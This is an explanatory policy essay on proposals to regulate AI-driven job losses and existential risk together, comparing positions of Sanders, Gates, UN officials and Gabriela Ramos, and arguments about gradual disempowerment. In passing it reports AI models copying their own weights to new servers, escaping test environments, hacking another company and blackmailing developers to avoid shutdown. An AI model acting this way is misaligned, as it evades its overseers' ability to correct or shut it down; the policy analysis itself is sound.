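# Regulating AI job losses and existential risk together under international oversight

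## What does it mean to regulate job losses and existential risk together?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can already do some paid work, and it may come to do much more. Some researchers also fear that the most advanced AI systems could escape human control and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. Some politicians, UN officials, scientists and campaigners argue that governments should regulate these two dangers together, under an international body. The terms used in the proposal come partly from labour economics and partly from the study of extreme risks, and people use several of them loosely, so the definitions come first.

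### The loss of work

Job displacement is the loss of paid work because AI does the tasks instead. Dismissal is the obvious form, but an employer who stops hiring or a customer who stops ordering can have the same effect.

Task automation, job loss and lasting unemployment are easy to confuse, but one does not always lead to the next. Suppose a translation agency has an AI system write first drafts, which a translator then corrects. The agency has automated a task, and she still has her job. If the agency then finds that four people correcting drafts can do the work of ten, and lets her go, she has lost her job. If she looks for two years and finds nothing comparable, because every other agency did the same, she is in lasting unemployment. But cheap drafts might bring in so many orders that the agency keeps all ten translators, and a translator who loses her job may find another kind of work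 within weeks.

Many of the large numbers in this debate describe only the start of that chain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are "exposed" to general-purpose AI. Exposure means that AI could affect the tasks in a job, whether by helping the worker or replacing them, so the 60% is not a forecast of job losses. The report also describes early evidence from online freelance markets, where AI seems to have reduced demand for writing and translation while increasing it for machine-learning programming and chatbot development.

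### The loss of control, and of the future

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to establish the term, which he applies in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) to risks that threaten the entire future of humanity. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, also include a permanent dystopia, which could be a world government whose AI surveillance is so thorough that nobody can ever overthrow it. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes Bostrom's earlier definition, from 2002, for setting the bar too high and demoting planetary-scale violence to a lesser class because humanity survives it.

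Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that humanity could survive. Hendrycks and colleagues put the death toll of the Black Death at about 200 million, and humanity recovered. Legislators often set a far lower threshold. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A politician who promises to regulate catastrophic AI risk may therefore mean an event the size of a bad industrial accident.

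On these definitions, mass unemployment, however miserable, is not an existential catastrophe, because people would survive it and could later reverse it. Some researchers think it could slowly become one. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, until the loss became effectively irreversible.

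Loss of control means that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", in the words of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). For example, if a system has copied itself onto servers that its developer cannot reach, switching off the original does not stop the copy. Bengio and colleagues mention a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). As of February 2026, they judged that models could not reliably complete other steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing.

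That is the active kind of loss of control, in which the system undermines its overseers. Bengio and colleagues also define a passive kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. For example, a tax office might have no official left who understands the assessments well enough to overrule them. The passive kind is much more closely related to job displacement, since an office that lets AI make its decisions will probably also replace the people who used to make them.

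Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4, a language model from the company OpenAI, was at the frontier in March 2023 and is nowhere near it today. Because the line moves, the expert group behind the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) refuses to fix it at any amount of computing power and defines the frontier by capability alone. (Their version is also a little wider. It takes in leading specialised models, and robots and software agents built on frontier models.)

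Superintelligence, which nobody has built, is AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. An example would be a single system that argues cases better than the best barristers and designs better AI than the engineers who made it. This definition is close to the wording of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most" instead of "essentially all". The difference is considerable for jobs, because people would still be better than the AI at some tasks under the press release's definition, but at almost none under the statement's.

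### Three meanings of "together"

Regulating job losses and existential risk together could mean including both in a shared list of concerns, using a shared policy instrument, or creating a shared institution. These options require very different levels of commitment.

A shared list is a single appeal that names both job losses and existential risk, and signing it doesn't commit anyone to a remedy. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, for instance, US senator Bernie Sanders asks how people will live if AI wipes out millions of jobs and whether humans could lose control of the planet. He addresses both questions to Congress and names no international body.

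A shared instrument is a single measure that acts on both job losses and existential risk. The usual candidate is slowing AI development, which would delay both the systems that might replace workers and those that might escape their makers' control. But even a halt to training more powerful models would only partly address job losses, because firms could still automate with the models they already have. Many other instruments, such as unemployment benefits or a reliable off-switch for AI systems, address only one of the two dangers.

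A shared institution is one body with both dangers in its mandate. It can use different instruments for each, such as separate departments for labour and model testing. Conversely, countries could use one instrument for both dangers without a shared institution, for example if twenty parliaments each passed the same tax on computing power.

A labour minister could sincerely sign an appeal that lists unemployment and extinction together, yet consistently oppose having one institution handle both. She might believe that benefits, retraining and dismissal law belong with national parliaments, because they raise the taxes and answer to voters, while the testing of frontier models needs a small international agency staffed by engineers.

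Her position has something in common with that of the World Internet Conference's experts in November 2026. They covered effects on employment and the risk of catastrophe in a single survey of frontier AI risks but called for different responses. They want sustained monitoring and early adjustment for effects that build up slowly, which they say include those on employment. For harm that could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want tests for dangerous capabilities before release, with thresholds set in advance and the option of a shutdown.

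### Four strengths of international oversight

"International oversight" is an equally broad term. It can mean standard-setting, monitoring, verification or enforcement by a body that answers to several states, and a government may readily accept a weak form of it while opposing a strong one.

The weakest way to regulate job losses and existential risk together is shared scientific assessment, in which experts from many countries agree on what they know and each government decides what to do with the result. The International AI Safety Report already works this way. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report covers both loss of control and labour markets, and makes no policy recommendations.

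Common standards go further. States might agree on how to test whether a model can help make a weapon, or on a capability threshold, which is a measured level of ability at which extra duties begin. Each state then applies the standard at home. The World Internet Conference's experts want evaluations coordinated in this way so that countries can interpret each other's results.

Verification means that outsiders check whether a state or company keeps to an agreed rule. An inspector might compare a developer's declared training runs with its data centre's records. An international inspectorate would presumably need to draw on national arrangements, which offer little to build on at present. When the World Internet Conference's experts assessed 24 countries, they found that most were weaker in verification than in setting up institutions, and that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements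 for reporting incidents and near misses.

The strongest form of oversight is binding limits with sanctions. States might agree by treaty that nobody may train a model beyond a certain threshold, and that a country that breaks the rule loses access to advanced chips. Only this form requires a government to give up the right to set its own policy, so a call for "international oversight of AI" is vague unless it specifies which form is meant.

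### Where the pairing came from

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) presented the two dangers together to a large public. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The signatories ask whether we should "automate away all the jobs" and, two questions later, whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. They called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

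The letter lists job losses and existential risk together and proposes a pause that partly addresses both, but it doesn't propose a shared institution to handle them. Its longer-term demands include regulatory authorities dedicated to AI and the tracking of large pools of computing power. Separately, it calls for "well-resourced institutions" to cope with economic and political disruption. It names no international body for either purpose. The six-month pause would mainly address existential risk, because developers and outside experts would spend it writing safety protocols, and nobody would be required to plan for displaced workers.

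In the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues grouped mass unemployment and the surrender of control to AI systems under one heading, the "AI race", meaning competition that pushes companies and states to automate quickly and cut corners on safety. Their proposed remedies included international coordination. They attributed both risks to a common cause, which the 2023 letter only implies in its criticism of an out-of-control race between laboratories.

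The institute returned to the theme on 22 October 2025 with the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bloomberg covered the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its short preamble lists concerns ranging from "human economic obsolescence" to "potential human extinction", including civil liberties and national security. The signatories include the economist Daron Acemoğlu and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

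Neither condition mentions jobs. If scientists were convinced that a superintelligence would stay under control, and the public wanted it, the signatories' terms would permit it even if it made nearly all human labour obsolete. The demand for public support may protect workers indirectly, because the public might refuse to consent to that. But the prohibition does not cover systems short of superintelligence, including those now changing the market for translators. As with the 2023 letter, worry about work helps explain why people signed, but the remedy addresses the worry about control much better.

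### What the full argument has to establish

Neither text makes the whole case for joint regulation under an international body. That case needs four claims:

1. **The dangers are connected.** One must feed the other, or both must spring from the same cause. If all they share is the word "AI", a shared list is as far as the argument goes.
2. **Both are serious enough to act on.** The evidence differs in kind. Displacement leaves traces in employment statistics, while nobody can wait to observe an extinction before deciding what to do about it.
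3. **Both cross borders.** One country's conduct must impose harm or cost on people in others, which economists call a cross-border externality. An AI system that spreads to servers abroad plainly does so. With the translator it is less clear, because her own country pays her benefits, though the firm whose software replaced her may be foreign.
4. **One arrangement handles them better than two.** This is a claim about institutions, and no fact about AI settles it alone.

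Someone could agree that AI job losses and existential risk are connected, serious and international, and still want a separate body for each. Air travel and epidemics are connected because aircraft carry infections, and crashes and pandemics are both deadly international problems. States still handle them through two agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the World Health Organization. Anyone who wants a single body for AI has to show what combining the two subjects would gain, for example that governments would trade concessions across them (issue linkage) that they would refuse in separate talks.

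## Who makes the case, and what do they ask for?

Many public figures now mention AI's threats to jobs and to human survival in the same speech, but very few ask an international body to deal with both. US senator Bernie Sanders, the philanthropist Bill Gates, the UN's human rights chief and the signatories of a 2025 appeal have all raised both subjects, but their international demands are almost entirely about dangerous AI systems. They leave employment to national governments or say little about who should handle it. The main exception is Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a group of mostly rich countries), who makes the clearest argument for joint oversight.

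### Sanders: jobs at home, superintelligence abroad

Sanders is the ranking member (the most senior member from the minority party) of the Senate committee that handles labour. His *Guardian* op-ed raised both dangers in a long series of questions, which began with who should be in charge of the transformation and also covered surveillance, robot soldiers and teenagers' friendships with chatbots. On jobs, he cited his own report, which estimated that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, including those of 40% of registered nurses and 65% of teaching assistants. On control, he cited Geoffrey Hinton, who had told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than people. Sanders connects the two dangers mainly through ownership, arguing that the same few unelected billionaires are paying for the technology behind both.

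Sanders made a fuller version of the argument in the Senate on 25 February 2026, warning of "massive job displacement" and then of superintelligent AI that could escape human control and threaten the human race (Congressional Record, 2026). He quoted AI executives at length because he thinks they want to replace workers in general, not just particular jobs. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, for example, has called AI "a general labor substitute for humans". Sanders could have used this point to link his two warnings more closely. A system that could replace nearly any worker would be close to the superintelligence he fears people could not control, so a government that stopped companies from building it would be addressing both dangers.

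In February, Sanders proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run their models. He told the Senate that it would give Americans time to work out how AI could benefit workers and how to make it safe, so the one measure is meant to address both problems. It would probably do more for jobs than a halt to training, since firms can't replace millions of people with AI unless they have enough computers to run it on. But companies would keep their existing data centres, and they could build new ones in other countries and sell the same software to American employers. Sanders added that a moratorium would give the "global community" time to work together on AI's risks, but he didn't say what that work should involve.

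Two months later he brought in other countries by video link. As Broadband Breakfast reported in *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), he hosted a 75-minute panel on 29 April with two researchers from North America and two from China. All four agreed that prominent warnings, such as Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, were not overstated. Jobs came up when the physicist Max Tegmark described superintelligence as AI that would outperform people at every job, but the panel focused on human survival. Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, raised a different economic worry, that an "AI divide" could leave most of the world without access to the technology. A government with that worry may want AI to spread faster through its economy, which would complicate efforts to slow automation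 by treaty.

Sanders closed the panel by saying that countries should come together on AI as they had on nuclear weapons and pandemics, two precedents that are about preventing mass death.

By September his proposals had become much stronger and no longer covered jobs. On 3 September the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, announced a bill he was preparing with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level regulator had set clear safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The regulator would monitor frontier AI systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the ban or the pause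 could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls to prevent anyone anywhere from developing superintelligence.

The bill might still protect some jobs because of how it defines superintelligence. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so, as well as systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is a lower bar than outperforming them at essentially everything, and depending on how broad a "broad range" is, the definition might cover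 models already on sale. An employer who wanted to replace a whole office would need a system of this kind, so a worldwide ban would protect office workers as a by-product, although software that only translates would stay legal.

Ten days after announcing the bill, Sanders called on President Donald Trump to negotiate a "comprehensive treaty" with China's president, Xi Jinping. The treaty would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported, to prevent AI from acting independently of human control. Sanders compared it to the nuclear arms agreement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev reached in 1987. Binding limits like these are the strongest form of oversight, but they wouldn't necessarily require an international body. Under the 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites without an international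 agency. If Trump and Xi copied that arrangement, it would create no institution that could later add a labour department. Chang Jun Yan, a military studies scholar in Singapore, told the BBC that a deal would be "next to impossible" because both states treat AI as a core national security interest.

None of Sanders's international proposals covers jobs. The bill's international clause covers only superintelligence, and the treaty would add a pause on other advanced AI. The pause would also delay some automation, but Sanders didn't give that as a reason for the pause.

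The summer's news probably contributed to this. On 10 August Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta after an OpenAI model had hacked into another company's computers and after reports that AI had helped to create new viruses. He asked them to honour their earlier promises and pause development, and he didn't mention jobs in that letter either. A senator can write a ban on a definite act, such as a break-in by an AI system, much more easily than a ban on a gradual fall in hiring.

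Sanders raised jobs again on 2 December, when he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". Common Dreams (2026) reported that the speech followed an announcement by Amodei that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models. Sanders spoke mainly about human extinction, but he also called AI an unprecedented threat to the economy, with millions of jobs potentially at stake. As in the op-ed, he listed both dangers together, but the legislation he offered in response targets only one of them. He plans to reintroduce his bill in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

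### Gates: one national plan, and a narrower international one

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates comes closer to proposing a shared institution, but a national one. In an essay of 26 August, he urged governments to build new institutions, protect some work for humans and rethink taxation, according to Virtualization Review's *AI's Double Warning* (2026). He also wanted an international organisation because countries with their own AI bodies "will still be exposed to risks that cross borders", as the Washington Examiner reported in *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*.

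A main question in this debate is whether lost jobs count as such a risk. Gates's examples that day suggest he had other risks in mind. He told Dastin of Reuters that he hoped to meet Xi and thought China might agree to restrict releases of potentially dangerous models if the United States did so first. He also wanted countries to monitor AI's ability to create molecules and carry out biological attacks.

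Gates was more specific on 4 December in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, which set out seven proposals for the incoming Congress. He predicted that AI would soon be "substantially better than people at most tasks" and wrote that "many jobs will disappear, some permanently", a passage quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Bill Gates Urges US Congress to Prioritize AI Action and Safety*. He conceded that the effect so far was small relative to the whole labour market, but argued that Congress would be too late if it waited for the effect to become much larger.

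The measures Bill Gates wants for workers are all national. IBTimes UK listed them in *Bill Gates Warns 'Many Jobs Will Disappear, Some Permanently'* (2026): better tracking of employment, data from AI companies on where their products assist or replace workers, money for retraining, and tax laws that favour employment over automation. He also wants lawmakers to consider reserving some jobs for humans, and he thinks teaching should be one of them. He believes only the federal government can respond at the necessary scale. This is a serious argument for leaving job losses out of an international body's remit, because a programme of that size needs tax revenue, which international bodies can't raise.

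On safety, Gates wants developers to share evaluations of their most advanced models with the government before release, particularly evaluations of biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. He would have one executive-branch body coordinate AI policy, which is now scattered across federal agencies. If that body covered his whole agenda, it would handle both jobs and loss of control, but only within one country. His international agenda is narrower. He wants a clearer framework by the 2027 G7 summit, which Trump is due to host, and cooperation with China, above all on cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

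Gates also wrote that preventing the problems would be "a lot easier if the technology were advancing at a slower pace". That is the reasoning for regulating job losses and existential risk together, but his seven proposals don't include a slowdown.

### The red lines appeal

The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, asked for international rules. They warned that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities and escalate risks including engineered pandemics, disinformation and "mass unemployment". They also cited experts who expect meaningful human control to become increasingly difficult in the coming years. More than 300 prominent people now support the call, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 recipients of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

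They want red lines, meaning prohibitions on uses and behaviours of AI that no country should allow. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes a suggested process that starts with nations drafting red lines and scientists publishing standards that outsiders can verify. Global forums would endorse the lines by 2026, and states would eventually negotiate a binding treaty. The examples CoinGeek reported include killing people without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

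A red line for unemployment is hard to imagine. Each of those examples is an act by an identifiable person, company or state, so a treaty can forbid it and an inspector can look for it. Mass unemployment would come from thousands of employers lawfully deciding to hire fewer people, and no single employer would have crossed a line. The campaigners may have seen this difficulty. When the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines warned in their launch press release of the risks humanity faces without binding international rules, they mentioned pandemics, disinformation, security threats, human rights abuses and the loss of human control, but not unemployment. The appeal therefore lists mass unemployment and existential risk together but proposes an instrument that suits only the second.

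### Two UN officials

A year later, red lines had reached the UN's Human Rights Council. In *HRC63*, his speech opening the council's session on 7 September, UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk (2026) said that he shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He said that AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid shutdown. CNA's *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* links the remark to the escape of OpenAI's agents in July.

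Türk's minimum demand was that the countries hosting AI, and those in its supply chains, should agree on red lines. He also called for independent verification and much closer cooperation on security within the industry. This would be quite strong oversight, starting with the fairly small group of states that have the data centres and chip factories. He then added that "we also need to consider" AI's effects on employment practices, democracy and the environment, but he proposed no rule, inspector or institution to deal with them. "Employment practices" is also vague, and could equally mean mass dismissals or software that screens job applicants unfairly.

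Türk also uses "existential" loosely. In *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'*, Farge reported for Reuters that the risks Türk's office said companies should reduce included disruptions to services, communications and democratic systems. Most of those would be catastrophic at worst, rather than existential. A week later, Türk wrote to states and AI developers that the race towards more powerful AI was a step towards "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", according to the Straits Times article *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*. If the phrase covers every aspect of life, it presumably covers work, but then it no longer refers specifically to extinction.

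In the letter, Türk called on states and companies to work through multilateral forums to govern frontier models, "grounded in international human rights law". That law could link the two dangers better than anything he said about them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, includes a right to life and, in Article 23, a right to work and to protection against unemployment. An official with a human rights mandate therefore has grounds to take up both dangers without first showing that one causes the other. Türk didn't make this argument in his speech, and if he had, he would still have needed to show that a human rights body can inspect AI laboratories well.

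UN Secretary-General António Guterres has warned about both AI and inequality, but those warnings aren't a call for joint regulation. On 16 September he named "three existential threats", which Asianet Newsable (2026) quoted as "runaway artificial intelligence, the climate crisis and the intolerable deepening of inequalities". He listed runaway AI and inequality separately, and he didn't say that AI was causing the inequality or mention jobs. He also seems to have used "existential" to mean something closer to "extremely serious", since inequality isn't existential in the strict sense. Five days later he welcomed a call led by Finland and Norway for states to explore an international institution for frontier AI models, a proposal about safety and security.

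### Ramos: the case for one body

In late September the UN Security Council discussed the existential risks of AI, with the heads of leading AI companies among the speakers. Ramos objected that the briefing left out AI's labour, social and economic consequences. In *Supervisión global de la IA ya*, an article IPS Journal published in English in October, she wrote that these consequences are already affecting people and "can be just as serious as losing control over AI agents".

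Ramos attributed the omission to the choice of speakers and the council's mandate. Apart from the representatives of member countries, Yoshua Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry, and nobody spoke for civil society or the Global South. The mandate is limited to peace and security, and many members said the council's work should not impinge on other UN agencies already dealing with AI. Ramos answered that "when everyone is in charge, no one is". She wants the institution to go further than Finland and Norway propose, and to evaluate AI systems for their impact on people as well as for dangerous capabilities.

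Ramos is calling for a shared institution, and she gives a reason that the others don't. If each body deals only with the part of AI within its mandate, effects outside the most powerful body's mandate will get less attention, even when they are just as harmful. She also compares the seriousness of labour effects with that of losing control over AI agents, and such a loss can be as limited as a break-in at one company. Her claim is therefore more modest than saying that unemployment is as bad as extinction, which would be much harder to defend.

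The Security Council's silence doesn't mean that nobody is in charge of work, since the International Labour Organization has been the UN's specialised agency for labour since 1946. A defender of separate treatment could say that the members who deferred to other agencies were right, and that those agencies should get more money and attention. Ramos's case depends on the further claim that agencies working separately will miss something important. Her saying about everyone being in charge expresses that claim, but she gives no example of a harm to workers that agencies missed because they worked separately.

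Her proposal also has a practical problem. An evaluator can test whether a model is able to do a bookkeeper's tasks, but not whether bookkeepers will then lose their jobs. That depends on prices, dismissal law and other factors that nobody can observe in a laboratory before release, which is when an evaluator would test for the ability to design a pathogen. An international body could still publish what it learned about automatable tasks, and labour ministries might find this early warning of possible displacement very useful. But the findings would give the body no obvious basis for blocking a model.

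Ramos's diagnosis partly supports remedies other than testing models. She complains that the council paid disproportionate attention to the technologies and how to fix them. She thinks many of the problems come from decades of globalisation that favoured capital over labour, and she regrets that Trump withdrew the United States from the 2021 agreement on a 15% minimum corporate tax. If she is right about the cause, tax agreements may do more for workers than any AI evaluation could. She partly allows for this when she writes that the new institution would need to cooperate with existing ones. But she still asks for international oversight of both kinds of harm, which goes well beyond what Sanders, Gates and the UN officials ask for.

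### The positions side by side

"Not joined" in the last column means that the proposal addresses only one of the two dangers.

| Who and when | On jobs | On existential risk | International step | Meaning of "together" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders, op-ed | Nearly 100 million US jobs at risk within a decade | People could lose control of the planet | None | Shared list |
| Sanders, Senate speech, 25 February 2026 (Congressional Record) | "Massive job displacement" | Superintelligence could threaten the human race | Time for the "global community" to cooperate | Shared list and shared instrument (US data-centre moratorium) |
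| Sanders, panel, 29 April 2026 (Broadband Breakfast) | Only in a description of superintelligence | Main subject | Countries to come together, as on nuclear weapons and pandemics | Not joined |
| Sanders and Casar, bill, 3 September 2026 | Nothing | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | US to pursue agreements against superintelligence | Not joined; some jobs protected as a by-product |
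| Sanders, treaty call, September 2026 (Common Dreams) | Nothing | AI acting independently of human control | US–China treaty: pause on advanced AI, ban on superintelligence | Not joined; a pause would delay some automation |
| Sanders, Senate speech, 2 December 2026 (Common Dreams) | Millions of jobs at stake | Possible human extinction | None reported | Shared list |
| Gates, essay and interview, 26 August 2026 (Washington Examiner, Dastin) | Protect some work, rethink taxation | Limits on potentially dangerous models | Global body for "risks that cross borders" | Shared list; unclear whether the body would cover jobs |
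| Gates, letter, 4 December 2026 | Some jobs will disappear permanently | Evaluations for loss of control before release | Framework by the 2027 G7 summit, cooperation with China | Shared list; possibly a shared institution within the US |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Names "mass unemployment" | Human control becoming increasingly difficult | Red lines, eventually a binding treaty | Shared list |
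| Türk, speech, 7 September 2026 | "Consider" effects on employment practices | Shares insiders' concern about existential risk | Red lines and independent verification | Shared list |
| Türk, letter, 14 September 2026 (The Straits Times) | Not in the quoted passages | "Existential risks to every aspect of our lives" | Multilateral action on frontier models | Not joined explicitly |
| Guterres, September 2026 (Asianet Newsable) | Inequality, with no mention of jobs | "Runaway artificial intelligence" | Welcomes the Finnish-Norwegian call | Shared list of AI and inequality, not of AI's two dangers |
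| Ramos, October 2026 | Labour effects can be as serious as losing control of AI agents | Accepts the need to oversee frontier AI | International body whose evaluations also cover AI's impact on people | Shared institution |

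## Could replacing workers lead to a loss of human control?

Ramos wants one body to regulate both dangers because she thinks separate agencies would overlook the harm to workers. The case for joint regulation would be much stronger if job displacement could itself lead to a loss of human control, because a safety regulator that ignored employment would then miss one of the ways disaster could happen. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his colleagues make the fullest argument that it could in their paper on gradual disempowerment, a process that does not require AI to rebel or suddenly become much more capable.

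### How influence could drain away

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why governments, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do the work that keeps the systems running, which gives them influence even when nobody asks for their opinion. A government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its decisions and soldiers who will obey orders, so it can't treat all of them very badly for very long. This kind of influence is easy to underestimate because no society has ever had to do without it.

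AI could make people unnecessary to firms and governments. Firms that kept their staff would lose business to firms whose AI did the same work more cheaply, and governments would rely less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to become far less responsive to people whose support they no longer need.

Suppose a government automates its tax office, then its courts and most of its army. Each step saves money and probably improves the service. Ministers follow AI advice on legislation because it is usually better than their own ideas. Nobody has decided to exclude the public, and every AI system has done what its operators wanted. But twenty years later, a general strike would barely slow the country down, and a president who ordered the army to fire on a crowd wouldn't have to worry about soldiers refusing.

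Losses of human control in the economy, politics and culture also make one another harder to reverse. People without wages can't spend much or give much to political campaigns, so firms and parties have less reason to please them. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for laws that allow more automation. As AI produces more of what people read and watch, it may spread the idea that handing decisions to AI is sensible or even admirable, and voters who believe this won't object to the next handover. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually be unable to get even the resources they need to live. Humanity could then die out without anything that looked like an attack.

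Mass unemployment would be more dangerous than it first appears if people lost their political influence along with their jobs, because they would need that influence to reverse it.

### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument, based mainly on money, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that powerful people look after ordinary people because ordinary people bring in revenue and can threaten a leader's position by voting or rebelling. A government that relies on income tax has a financial reason to build schools, since educated workers earn more and pay more tax.

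A rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, has much less reason to invest in its people, because the oil sells for the same price whether or not the country's children can read. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of such countries to grow more slowly and stay poorer than their natural wealth would suggest. Drago and Laine's starkest example is the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

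*The Intelligence Curse* predicts that AI will have the same effect as oil wealth, only more strongly. An oil state still needs some people to extract the oil, and it has to plan for when the oil runs out. A state that lived on AI profits would face neither constraint. *The Intelligence Curse* describes displacement as starting with freezes on entry-level hiring and moving up through companies in waves of layoffs.

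Drago and Laine also argue that a job isn't safe just because customers will always want a human to do it. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, but a state that earns nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. Gates's suggestion that lawmakers reserve teaching for humans would run into this problem, because a law keeping AI out of the classroom would not necessarily fund teachers' salaries.

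Hendrycks and colleagues describe a more direct route to dependence on AI. They argue that companies that refuse to automate lose out to competitors, just as a clothing company with manual looms would, and that the resulting mass unemployment could leave people dependent on whoever owns the AI. Even if generous benefits gave everyone who lost a job plenty to live on, they warn, people would have few reasons to learn difficult skills. People would hand over one function after another for convenience, until nobody understood how civilisation worked well enough to take any of them back. They compare this to the film *WALL-E*. They add that once AI runs power grids and other vital infrastructure, people may refuse to make the sacrifices needed to keep a working off-switch.

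These writers all think competition makes the process hard to stop, and this is their main reason for wanting countries to act together. A country that kept people in its army and civil service could fall behind one that didn't. Hendrycks and colleagues call for new institutions to solve such problems and believe that a failure to coordinate would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues want policies that protect human influence and research that measures how much of it people have lost, but they concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. These writers give a reason for international coordination but don't show what sort of body could achieve it.

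### A budget that balances without workers

A hypothetical state raises 100 units of revenue a year, 60 of them from taxes on wages. AI then halves total wages. With wage tax rates unchanged, those taxes bring in only 30 units, and the state makes up the missing 30 by taxing AI profits.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages | 60 | 30 |
| Revenue from AI profits | 0 | 30 |
| Other revenue | 40 | 40 |
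| Total revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Loss if a strike cuts a year's wages by a tenth | 6 | 3 |
| Gain if better schools raise wages by a tenth | 6 | 3 |

The finance minister has as much money as before and could still pay for every hospital and pension, but strikers can now do only half as much damage to her budget. Suppose the better schools, which used to pay for themselves, cost 5 units a year and now lose 2. A minister who looked only at revenue would cancel them. She would also have to start worrying about the AI companies. If their profits fell by a tenth, she would lose 3 units, as much as if everybody's wages fell by a tenth, and a handful of companies can threaten to leave far more easily than millions of workers can.

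Whether a state can pay its bills is therefore a separate question from whether it needs its people. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) addresses the first question. In its simulations, when a state pays everyone a basic income out of a 15% income tax, its debt grows faster than the economy, while states with adequate taxes stay solvent. The simulations assume full employment, so they leave out the problem that worries Sanders and Gates. When AI companies respond to a tax on their profits by supplying less, output falls to about 78% of what it would be without the tax.

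The usual remedy proposed for mass unemployment is to tax AI and share out the money. This would do a lot to prevent poverty, but it would also make the government's revenue depend more on AI companies and less on workers. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing the use of AI models and for passing the tax soon, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The timing makes sense, because voters who already receive money from such a tax will fight to keep it. But they would have to rely on their votes, because they would no longer have the protection that came from being useful as workers.

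### Would voters and owners keep their power?

Votes may be enough to protect people. Pensioners earn no wages, yet few democratic governments dare to cut their pensions. If governments looked after people mainly for their tax revenue, pensioners should be doing much worse than they are.

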